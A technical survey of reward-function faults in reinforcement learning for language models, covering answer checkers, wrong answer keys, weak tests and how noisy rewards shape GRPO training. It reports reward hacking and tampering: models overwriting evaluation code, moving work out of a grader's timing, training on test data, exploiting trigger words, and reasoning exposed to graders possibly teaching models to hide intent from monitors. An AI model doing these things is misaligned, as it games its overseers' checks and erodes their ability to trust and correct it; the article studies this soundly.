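|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl's checker | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The first checker mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret LaTeX, which probably explains most of the gap between them. On mathematics, at least 99 percent of the answers that each checker accepted were right. Their rejections were less reliable. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° when the key was π/4. Another gave the formula n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the key was the equivalent C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four things from n.

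Recall was lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated and so more difficult for the rules to match. If this continues, a checker that was good enough for one generation of models will reject more of the next generation's correct answers, even if its code doesn't change.

Math-Verify's average recall on mathematics was 93 percent here, compared with 79.9 percent for its LaTeX configuration in Xin's audit. The difference suggests that the audit overstates the rate of false negatives in real outputs. Models often write an answer in much the same form as the key, so a test that deliberately varies the form produces more rejections than real outputs do. Xin suggests instead that the audit gives a lower bound on false negatives, because its rewrites cover only formatting and simple equivalence.

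Instead of relying on hand-written rules, a grader can use a language model to compare the answers. This helps with cases such as π/4 and 45°, where a marker has to understand the question. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the model-based verifier with the highest recall accepted 96 to 98 percent of correct answers on the four mathematics datasets, with almost no loss of precision (the share of accepted answers that are right). Its developers had trained it for this task. A 1.5-billion-parameter model without that training accepted only 72 to 78 percent, fewer than Math-Verify, because it overthought easy cases.

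Model-based verifiers are also easier to fool. Huang and colleagues tested them with obviously worthless answers to 471 problems. A small Qwen mathematics model accepted empty symbols such as a lone "{" 44 percent of the time. The trained verifier with the best recall accepted wrong answers that came with an explanation 28.5 percent of the time. Another trained verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, almost never accepted either kind of answer.

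A verifier can have high precision even if it accepts many of the wrong answers it is given. On MATH-500, one language-model verifier accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones, according to Gupta and Joshi. If nine out of ten responses were correct, its precision would still be about 0.96, because there would be few wrong answers to accept.

### When a rejection counts as a bug

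In most of these error rates, every rejected correct answer counts as the checker's fault. Xin's more careful audit uses a *contract matrix*, a table that records, for each checker and each group of rewrites, whether the checker's stated scope includes those rewrites. Xin counts the rejection of a correct answer as a defect only if the answer's form is within that scope. Otherwise Xin reports the rejection as ambiguity in the specification and leaves it out of the failure count.

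The string normaliser rejected all 19,952 boxed answers, but this is not a bug in the normaliser. It has no extraction step and was never described as having one, so whoever uses it is supposed to remove the box first.

If the key is 1/2 and a model answers 2/4, whether failing to accept the answer is a defect depends on the parser's contract. In Xin's matrix, the cascade crashes on all 2,062 unreduced fractions, and these crashes are defects because its contract covers such fractions. The string normaliser rejects the same 2,062, but this is not a defect because its contract doesn't cover them. Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration accepted them all. cobi-inc's grader rejects 2/4 on purpose. According to a comment in its code, an unreduced fraction should not be marked correct, and many mathematics teachers would agree. Oddly, the same grader accepts 0.25 for 1/4 but rejects 2/8, because its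 rule about reduced form applies only when both answers are fractions.

A contract can also change while the code stays the same. Hugging Face's public leaderboard required models to end with a set sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A model that wrote "So it's \frac{1}{9}" got no credit, even if the answer was one ninth. In October 2024, ChuckMcSneed asked in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* why a strong model had such a low mathematics score. The leaderboard's staff replied that the model had not followed the format shown in its examples. They said the test was meant to assess format-following as well as mathematics, though they were considering a looser rule.

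Four months later, Hugging Face described the same evaluation as "broken" and replaced the checker with Math-Verify. The company re-evaluated 3,751 models, which gained an average of 61 correct answers out of 1,324. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores, because they usually put their answers in boxes that the old checker could not read. Rejecting an unformatted "1/9" was a design choice when the stated aim was to test both mathematics and the ability to follow a format, but it became a fault once the aim was to test mathematics alone.

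One weakness of the contract matrix is that a checker with a narrower contract has fewer ways to fail. If all 31,266 equivalent pairs count, the string normaliser's acceptance rate falls from 95.2 percent to about 87 percent, level with the cascade, and the rate for Math-Verify's plain-expression configuration falls from 53.8 percent to about 42 percent. A checker whose contract covered only exact string comparison could reject nearly every rewrite and have no defects. OpenAI describes the grading code it released with PRM800K, a dataset of marked mathematics solutions, as "designed to be conservative" and warns that it will sometimes reject correct answers. Read literally, that warning covers every false negative the code could produce.

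Someone also has to decide which answer formats each checker is meant to support. Xin calls these decisions a judgement and published them so that others could dispute them. One that could be disputed is the decision never to count a checker's rejection of a boxed answer as a defect. Hugging Face lists boxes among the formats that Math-Verify supports and recommends that developers tell models to use them, yet Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration rejected nearly 5,000 boxed answers, about a quarter of the total. Counting those rejections would raise the failures recorded for this configuration from roughly 6,300 to about 11,000, and the share caused by whitespace would fall from 93 percent.

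Even so, the distinction is useful because it shows who should act. If Math-Verify fails to read a form that its documentation covers, its maintainers should fix it. If a team wants to reward every answer of equal value but chooses a grader that accepts only reduced fractions, the grader's maintainers have nothing to fix. The reward code still departs from the team's specification, so the training run has a bug even though every component works as documented.

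## Wrong inputs, wrong answer keys and unprotected test code

If a parser rejects 0.5 when the answer key is 1/2, the bug is in the reward function. A reward can also be wrong when the reward function works correctly. The surrounding program may pass it the wrong text, the answer key may contain a mistake, or the program being graded may have access to the test code.

### Reasoning that graders were not meant to see

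Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People and other models monitor this text because it can show that a model is about to cheat or deceive someone. Developers often try to keep it out of the reward, because a model that loses points for writing down a bad intention may simply learn to stop writing it down. Anthropic (2025) said in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued its "practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought".

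Anthropic's reward code has broken this rule at least twice. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports a technical error that made the reward depend on the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). These episodes came disproportionately from later in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

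In April, Anthropic disclosed a much larger case in a risk report on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. An error in some training environments had let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reasoning also went to preference models, which are reward models trained on comparisons.

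The same error affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic does not give a separate percentage for either model or say when the error began or when its staff noticed it. The February system card mentions only the small error, and its list of corrections, which runs to 6 March, does not add the large one. The large error therefore probably went unnoticed throughout the training of Opus 4.6 and for at least a month after its release.

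This error changes the reward without any change to the scoring rule. Suppose a model tries four times to fill in a spreadsheet and each time makes up a figure it could not find. A grader that reads only the finished spreadsheets misses this and gives each attempt 1 point. But in two of the attempts, the model's reasoning shows that it made up the figure. If the program also passes the reasoning to the grader, those two attempts get 0. The reward has changed from g(answer) to g(reasoning, answer), although the grader g is the same.

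With GRPO, the model learns nothing from the first version, because every attempt scores the group's average. In the second version, the two attempts that don't admit to inventing figures get +1 and the two that do get −1. The update makes admissions rarer but doesn't discourage inventing figures, since all four attempts did that.

The grader arguably grades the candid attempts more accurately in the second version, because a spreadsheet with an invented figure deserves no reward. The fault is therefore hard to classify as a false positive or a false negative. The designers wanted accurate grades, but they also wanted the model to keep writing candidly, and giving the grader more information can improve its accuracy while making the model less candid.

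Anthropic is uncertain how much the error affected Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 percent of runs with long reasoning, compared with about 0 percent for earlier models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's control over its reasoning text, and still rates the ability as low. In a mathematics test, paraphrased reasoning worked as well as the original. This is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but the test would not detect whether a model had learned to leave something out.

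A larger change occurred between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, when the share of SHADE-Arena runs in which the model's reasoning referred to the secret task fell from 74 to 26 percent. The February system card suggests two possible causes: training on the reasoning of earlier models, and a tendency to write reasoning-like text in answers, which training does score. The larger error is now a third possible cause. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to separate the causes, and Anthropic does not report retraining a model without the error.

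### How much the exposure mattered

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for accidentally training against Claude's chain of thought (CoT) more than once. It argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the first error. Redwood is also less confident now that Claude's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. It worries most that developers of later, more dangerous models may depend on safety tests that a similar mistake has spoiled without anyone noticing.

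Redwood estimates that a few hours spent reading exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes would have exposed the larger error during the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100). The small error would have been much harder to find this way, since 100 episodes would include an affected one less than 1 percent of the time. Redwood admits that it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic.

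Redwood also concedes that Anthropic disclosed the errors itself and that Anthropic's risk assessment relied little on readable reasoning, so Redwood does not treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. One of the post's authors guesses that Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models, but mainly because Claude sometimes reasons in its answers, where training can legitimately affect the text.

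A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* doubted that the larger error had any effect, arguing that only the completed task matters in computer use and office work, so the reasoning should not have influenced the score. This would be right for code that only checks whether a file has the correct contents. Someone replied that a grading model might well apply general rules of conduct, and that even one judging only task completion would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's remark about preference models makes the reply more convincing, but the company does not say how many of the affected episodes those models graded.

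Redwood's post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI later reported that its own graders had also seen reasoning, in 1.5 percent of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and its measure of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on that measure.

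Redwood wrote that this evidence removed about 80 percent of its added concern. Its remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalised only those, the penalty would apply to 1.5 trajectories in 100,000 overall (Redwood's figure, 1.5 in 10,000, seems to be a slip). An average over all scores would not show such a small effect, but training runs are so large that the penalty might still teach the model not to mention the goal. Redwood estimates a probability of about 3 percent that these models learned to suppress something of this kind.

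The exposure is a fault at stage four of the reward computation, where the code reads its inputs. It could therefore count as a channel failure, although the channel carried too much rather than losing or garbling anything. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leakage of reasoning into the grading and misspecified rewards, the paper's own subject, as separate threats to monitoring.

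Whether showing a model's reasoning to graders counts as a bug depends on the specification. Graders also saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, but Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities about whether Anthropic wanted to avoid it. If nobody had decided to keep the reasoning out of the reward, the code that passed it to graders did not depart from any specification. Only the later incidents would then clearly be bugs, even though the effect on the model could be the same.

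### Wrong answers in the key

Answer keys contain many errors, according to estimates that Gupta and Joshi collect from other studies. About 20 percent of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, the dataset of marked mathematics solutions, as are 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. In a sample of Text2SQL data, where the task is to turn a question into a database query, 62 percent of items had annotation errors.

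These percentages count different things and are weak evidence about an average reward. A faulty reference program in HumanEval matters if someone uses it to generate the tests' expected outputs, while a wrong final answer in a mathematics dataset directly affects the score. It can also be difficult to tell a bad key from a bad checker. In one study, researchers collected model answers that had been marked wrong to use as deliberately bad labels, but 16.4 percent of them were right. They had been marked wrong because the reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence checks had failed.

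A parsing fault affects many questions, so a model can adapt to it with a general habit, such as writing fractions instead of decimals, whereas a wrong key affects only one question. Suppose the right answer is 24, the key is 48 and the model gives eight answers. If all eight are 24, they all get 0 and give GRPO no learning signal. If one of them is 48 by accident, the update makes that answer more likely and the seven correct ones less likely. Unless 48 comes from a mistake in method that the model can copy, the model can get the reward reliably only by memorising that answer for that question.

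Something like this seems to have happened to Opus 4.6. Its system card describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning swings between two answers, often with expressions of distress. In the card's example, the model correctly calculates the area of a triangle as 24 several times but keeps writing 48, the answer that training had wrongly rewarded. "I keep writing 48 by accident," it writes, and later, "I think a demon has possessed me." In its final response, it derives 24 correctly but still gives 48 as its answer.

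Anthropic also used an attribution graph, which shows how a model's internal features contribute to its output, to trace the 48 back to a feature that makes the model more likely to output "48". This feature was already active while the model was processing the problem, before it had calculated anything. A second tool, which describes a model's internal activity in words, produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48". Both results support the explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

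The evidence for a general pattern is weaker. Anthropic says it often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect labels but gives no rate, so it's unclear how many wrong keys cause thrashing or how often it occurs when the key is right. A feature related to panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5 percent of reinforcement learning episodes, but it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning without visible distress, so this figure doesn't measure how common thrashing is. Anthropic did not see such behaviour in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. It had seen similar cases with Opus 4.5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview also has a section on thrashing.

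A gap between a model's reasoning and its answer does not by itself mean the answer key is wrong, because the Qwen models that always chose option A showed the same gap after training on correct rewards.

Whether a wrong key is a bug depends on how the designers worded the specification. If the specification awards a point when the final answer equals the reference answer, as in the earlier mathematics example, then the code follows it exactly when it gives 48 a point. If the specification awards a point for a *correct* answer, the reward departs from the specification. Either way, the fix is to change the data, because no line of the program is faulty.

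### Tests that accept broken programs

For programming tasks, the answer key is usually a set of tests that run the model's program on chosen inputs and check what it does. Even good tests cover only a few of the possible inputs and properties. If the tests for a sorting function check only that its output is in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list passes them all, even though the test code works as intended.

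Gaps in tests are common in the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey. Expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3 to 28.9 percent, depending on how many attempts each model had. The original tests for MBPP, another set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3 percent of a base model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the larger set had also rejected correct programs.

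Larger tasks have the same problem. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair faults in real software projects. When researchers searched for incorrect repairs that would pass the tests, they found one for 28.5 percent of the tasks they sampled, and for 18.4 percent with a single attempt. For R2E-Gym, a similar collection, the figure was at least 25 percent. These figures measure how many tasks have an exploitable gap, not how often a model in training would find one.

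Adding tests can replace false positives with false negatives. When language models wrote additional tests for these repair tasks, 61.9 percent of the tests were defective and rejected the reference repair.

Formal proofs have a related weakness, even though the checker is extremely reliable. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can guarantee that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but not that the statement expresses the problem the designers intended. An audit of five benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were empty and therefore too easy to prove, while others could not be proved at all.

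In all these cases the model's output has no effect on the test code. But tests have to run a program to judge it, and on a poorly protected system the program may be able to change the tests, the stored answers or the recorded results. Gupta and Joshi list training experiments in which a model could overwrite the code that evaluated it, and some of the models learned to do it.

### Where exploiting a bug becomes tampering

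A gap in the tests exists before the model writes anything. If the model's output earns reward because of that gap, the model is exploiting a bug. In reward tampering, the model alters the reward process itself.

One way to tell exploitation from tampering is to imagine locking every part of the reward process except the model's own submission. If the submission still earns the reward, the model exploited a fault; otherwise, it tampered. The empty list still passes the incomplete sorting test when that test is locked, so returning it is exploitation. A program that replaces a record of failure with a record of success earns nothing once the record is locked, so it is tampering.

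The online notes *Reward Hacking* describe two incidents from evaluations of Mythos Preview that are closer to the line between exploitation and interference. In one, the model had to make training code run faster and moved the work to a part of the program that the grader did not time. In the other, it had to build a forecasting system, found the grader's test data and trained the system on them. Both count as exploitation because a lock against changes would not have affected either score. The second could be called interference in a looser sense, because test data no longer measure forecasting ability once the system has been trained on them. But the model only read the data, and preventing that would require a lock against reading.

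The same rule applies when the grader is a language model. Anthropic mentions a case in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepts it. Locking the grader's parameters and instructions would not change its verdict, so the model has exploited a weak grader.

The hardest case is a program that, when the tests run it, changes the code or record that decides its score. The model has only submitted text, as it was supposed to. If the developers restored the machine and ran the same program again, it would earn the same undeserved reward. The reward process, viewed as a function from submitted text to score, has not changed. The model found an existing bug that gives this program a point.

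But the developers' test did not decide the result, because the program interfered with it while it was running. Under the locking rule, this is tampering, which seems the better answer because it identifies the right repair, isolating the program from the code and files that grade it. Adding more tests would not help if the program can overwrite their results too. The empty-list case needs a better test because isolation would not fix it.

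This rule does not depend on the model's intent. A program might accidentally overwrite a results file because it uses the same file name. If the change produced a reward, training would reinforce it just as it would a deliberate attack. Reserving the word "tampering" for deliberate acts would require separate evidence of intent. The model's reasoning might provide that evidence, but it is less reliable if graders have been scoring it.

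This kind of tampering still depends on an existing weakness. The developers left the test code writable, either because they forgot to implement a protection they had specified or because they never specified one. Anthropic similarly lists "an incorrect reward signal, or vulnerability in the environment design" as examples of causes of reward hacks that its staff should repair. Before training Mythos Preview, the company checked its environments for such problems and fixed many of them, but it missed some and trained the model on the affected environments.

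## What faulty rewards do to training

A wrong score can slow training down, stop it early or reverse it, and some wrong scores make no difference at all. The outcome depends partly on how the learning algorithm turns scores into updates. GRPO encourages or discourages each answer according to its *advantage* over the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

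A fault in one answer's score therefore changes the update for the whole group.

### From a wrong score to a wrong update

Suppose a model gives four answers, A to D, and only A and B are right.

| What the verifier does | Scores | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores all four correctly | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reverses every score | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
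| Misses B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Accepts C | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Misses A and B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reversing the scores flips the sign of every advantage, so the update is just as strong but in the wrong direction. If a parser misses B, the update discourages B as much as it discourages the wrong answers, as happened to "0.5" in the earlier example.

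If the verifier rejects every right answer the model gives to a question, the model learns nothing from that question. This is common early in training. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on difficult mathematics problems, their rule-based verifier found no right answer for 50 percent of the questions, but language models that re-marked the answers found none for only 35 percent. So for 15 percent of the questions, Qwen had given at least one right answer and got no credit.

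This calculation removes the effect of some bugs. If a program returns 10 instead of 1 for a right answer, or adds 5 to every score, the advantages stay the same. The first bug would matter if the program also subtracted a KL penalty from the score, because the penalty would then count for a tenth as much.

### Random errors and J

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on anything else about the question or the answer. Two numbers then describe the verifier: its false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FNR), which is the share of right answers that it rejects. Together they give

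J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, or J. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that tosses a coin or accepts everything has a J of 0. For a full sign flip, both error rates are 1 and J is −1.

J matters because of what happens to the average score. A right answer gets 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one gets FPR. The difference between them is J, so for any answer

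average reported score = FPR + J × true score

The FPR term is the same for every answer, so subtracting the group mean removes it. If a share c of the answers is right, an answer's score minus the group mean averages J × (true score − c), which is the correct signal multiplied by J. Random errors weaken the signal, or reverse it if J is negative, but they do not favour one right answer over another.

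*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that after dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the reported scores, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. If half the answers are right, the FPR is 0.2 and the FNR is 0.1, then J is 0.7 and σ is about 0.50. The gap is therefore about 1.4, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier.

From this they derive an equation for the probability p that the model answers a question wrongly. In its simplest form, with η for the learning rate, it is

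dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. Errors in the reward then change only how fast it learns, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. If J is exactly zero, p does not tend to change. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the model loses abilities it had. The equation also implies that a model that never answers a question correctly will not learn to do so with any verifier, because p stays at 1.

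With a KL penalty, random errors affect where training ends as well as how fast it goes. They weaken the reward but not the penalty, and training settles where the two balance. If J is above zero, the model ends up better than it started but still makes some mistakes, and a lower J leaves it closer to where it started. If J is below zero, the penalty prevents a total collapse.

### Experiments with random errors

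Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, without a KL penalty. They treated the unit test results as correct, flipped some at random, and trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
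| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

The last result is larger than the formula suggests. If the model starts with 12.8 percent accuracy on every problem, the formula implies that the run at J = −0.1 should at first lose accuracy less than a third as fast as the slower run at J = 0.3 gains it. But the run at J = −0.1 lost 12.6 points in total, almost all of its starting accuracy, while the slower run at J = 0.3 gained 1.8. Rad and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. A deteriorating model may write longer answers that hit the length limit, and the training software scores these as 0.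 That would add false negatives and lower J further.

The two runs at J = 0.3 also ended differently, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are more harmful than false negatives. The formula suggests that which error is more harmful depends on how accurate the model already is. For the same J, false positives give a larger σ than false negatives when most answers are wrong, and the reverse is true when most are right. A larger σ means slower learning, so false positives should slow training more early on, and false negatives more later.

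Gupta and Joshi report several other experiments with random flips. In one, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40 percent of questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.85 percent without flips. At 50 percent (J = 0), it did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent (J = 0.4), where the theory predicts only a delay. In another study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

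J describes the average update, but real training uses only a few answers per question. Rad and colleagues note that this adds random drift around the average. A model that rarely answers correctly might drift too far to recover. This could explain the Llama result, but Gupta and Joshi do not identify a cause.

How the errors are spread also matters. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping all the scores for up to 15 percent of questions kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10 percent of individual scores lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that when a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, flipping every score leaves them equal and causes no update, while flipping one score creates a large advantage where there should be none.

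### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Unlike a random error, a systematic error can become more or less frequent as the model changes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so they could add faults to the checker and still measure true accuracy.

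The experiments used two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, each trained for 500 steps. At each step, the model answered 64 new questions four times each. In some runs, the checker made random errors in one direction, at a rate of 20 or 50 percent. In others, it rejected right answers in a certain format, accepted wrong answers that were close enough, or accepted anything that contained a chosen word. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions for some of the runs. Before training, Qwen got 20.6 percent right and OLMo 16.2 percent.

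| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal training |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that contain `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are off by less than 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
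| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a *delay*, the model learns more slowly but ends up with similar accuracy. In a *plateau*, its accuracy rises but levels off below that of the clean run. In a *collapse*, its accuracy falls, in this case to almost zero. The label "delay" fits OLMo's result only loosely, because its 80.0 percent accuracy is 13.5 points below the clean run's.

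The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote around them. With "Certainly", they opened with "Certainly!" and then did the sum as usual. With "python", they wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output. Early in training, answers worked out in the usual way earned an average reward of about 0.2 because about a fifth of them were right, while answers containing "python" always earned 1. Once every answer contained the word, they all scored 1 and all the advantages were 0, so the reward could not lead the models back to doing the arithmetic.

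The plateaus arise in a similar way. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so more exact answers earned little extra reward. Some of the improvement before a plateau may reflect more consistent output rather than better arithmetic. The Qwen model rose to 64.3 percent, but it had already scored 53.3 percent before training when Egashira and colleagues sampled its words less randomly.

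No one could have predicted the collapse from J. This checker never rejects a right answer, so its J is 1 − FPR, which cannot fall below 0. Judging by the sign of J, the worst possible result is that learning stops.

The initial error rate is also misleading. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted, so that it allowed errors on only one side of the true value. The new checker made strictly fewer mistakes on any set of answers, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range taught the models to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

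### When a trigger causes a collapse

To explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python", Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t, written C(t). It is the average advantage, calculated from true scores, of the answers that contain t. In the four-answer example, C(t) is +1 for a trigger that appears only in A and B, and 0 for one that appears only in A and C. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same question.

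They then trained OLMo 51 times, choosing a different three-word phrase each time and using a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Before this training, the model used each phrase in 5 to 15 percent of its answers. These four phrases illustrate the pattern, with true reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
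| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage is the most dangerous. One such phrase, "reason step by", comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. A rarer phrase with a negative value did little harm, because the model learned to give right answers without it. Phrases with a positive value spread along with the right answers, even if they were fairly rare at first, and training plateaued. The evidence from these 51 runs is limited, because each phrase had only one run and 18 runs ended early.

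A trigger has no effect if the model never uses it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, and its results with that faulty checker resembled those with a correct one. But it was more vulnerable to approximate checking. Its training collapsed at almost every tolerance, and plateaued even at a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. The checker that Xin found accepting answers off by one used the same relative tolerance.

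Making a trigger less reliable also helps. When "python" worked half the time, the models stopped exploiting it. When it worked 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then partly recovered after about step 100. This makes sense if training favors whichever strategy earns more reward. Solving the arithmetic honestly can eventually earn an average reward above 0.5 or even 0.8, but never more than a trigger that always works.

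The basic pattern held for OLMo3-32B and for two other learning algorithms. It also appears with verifiers whose errors nobody added deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve stock openings. After a model was trained against this judge, 94.26 percent of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another experiment, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward but hardly affected accuracy on new problems. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, so a model does not always learn to exploit systematic false positives.

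Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, describe false positives as "attractors" of training, because the update reinforces any shortcut that passes the checks. On TACO, a set of programming problems, the public tests caught 88 percent of the wrong programs written by Qwen3-4B and never rejected a right one, so J, the pass rate of right programs minus that of wrong ones, was 0.88. Yet 64.5 percent of the programs that passed were wrong, because the model wrote so many wrong programs. GRPO with these tests as the reward still raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 13.6 to 15.9 percent. A reward that goes mostly to wrong answers can still teach a model something useful if each right answer is more likely to receive it than each wrong one.

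### When random rewards improve a model

Some models improve even when J predicts no learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. It rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched a wrong key, which makes J negative. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, according to Gupta and Joshi, and the gains for Qwen largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

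*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Over many random updates, this may favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which works well for it. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of its answers with code rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent under spurious rewards.

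Another explanation is that the model had seen the test questions before. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8 percent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced clear gains, while random rewards produced only small and unstable ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion.

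Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both accounts in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they turned clipping off. Random rewards also helped QwQ-32B and a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs, but not the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The Llama result is weak evidence against memorisation, since they say the models that this version came from had also seen MATH-500. The result for the smaller Qwen model suggests only that having seen the test is not enough for random rewards to help.

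The paper's explanation is that stronger models lose less from random rewards because they have fewer wrong answers to reward by accident. In its analysis, the expected loss of signal is n(G − n)/G when n of G answers are right. For 16 answers, this is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But correct rewards would have provided a total signal of the same size, so the signal that remains averages zero. The calculation helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

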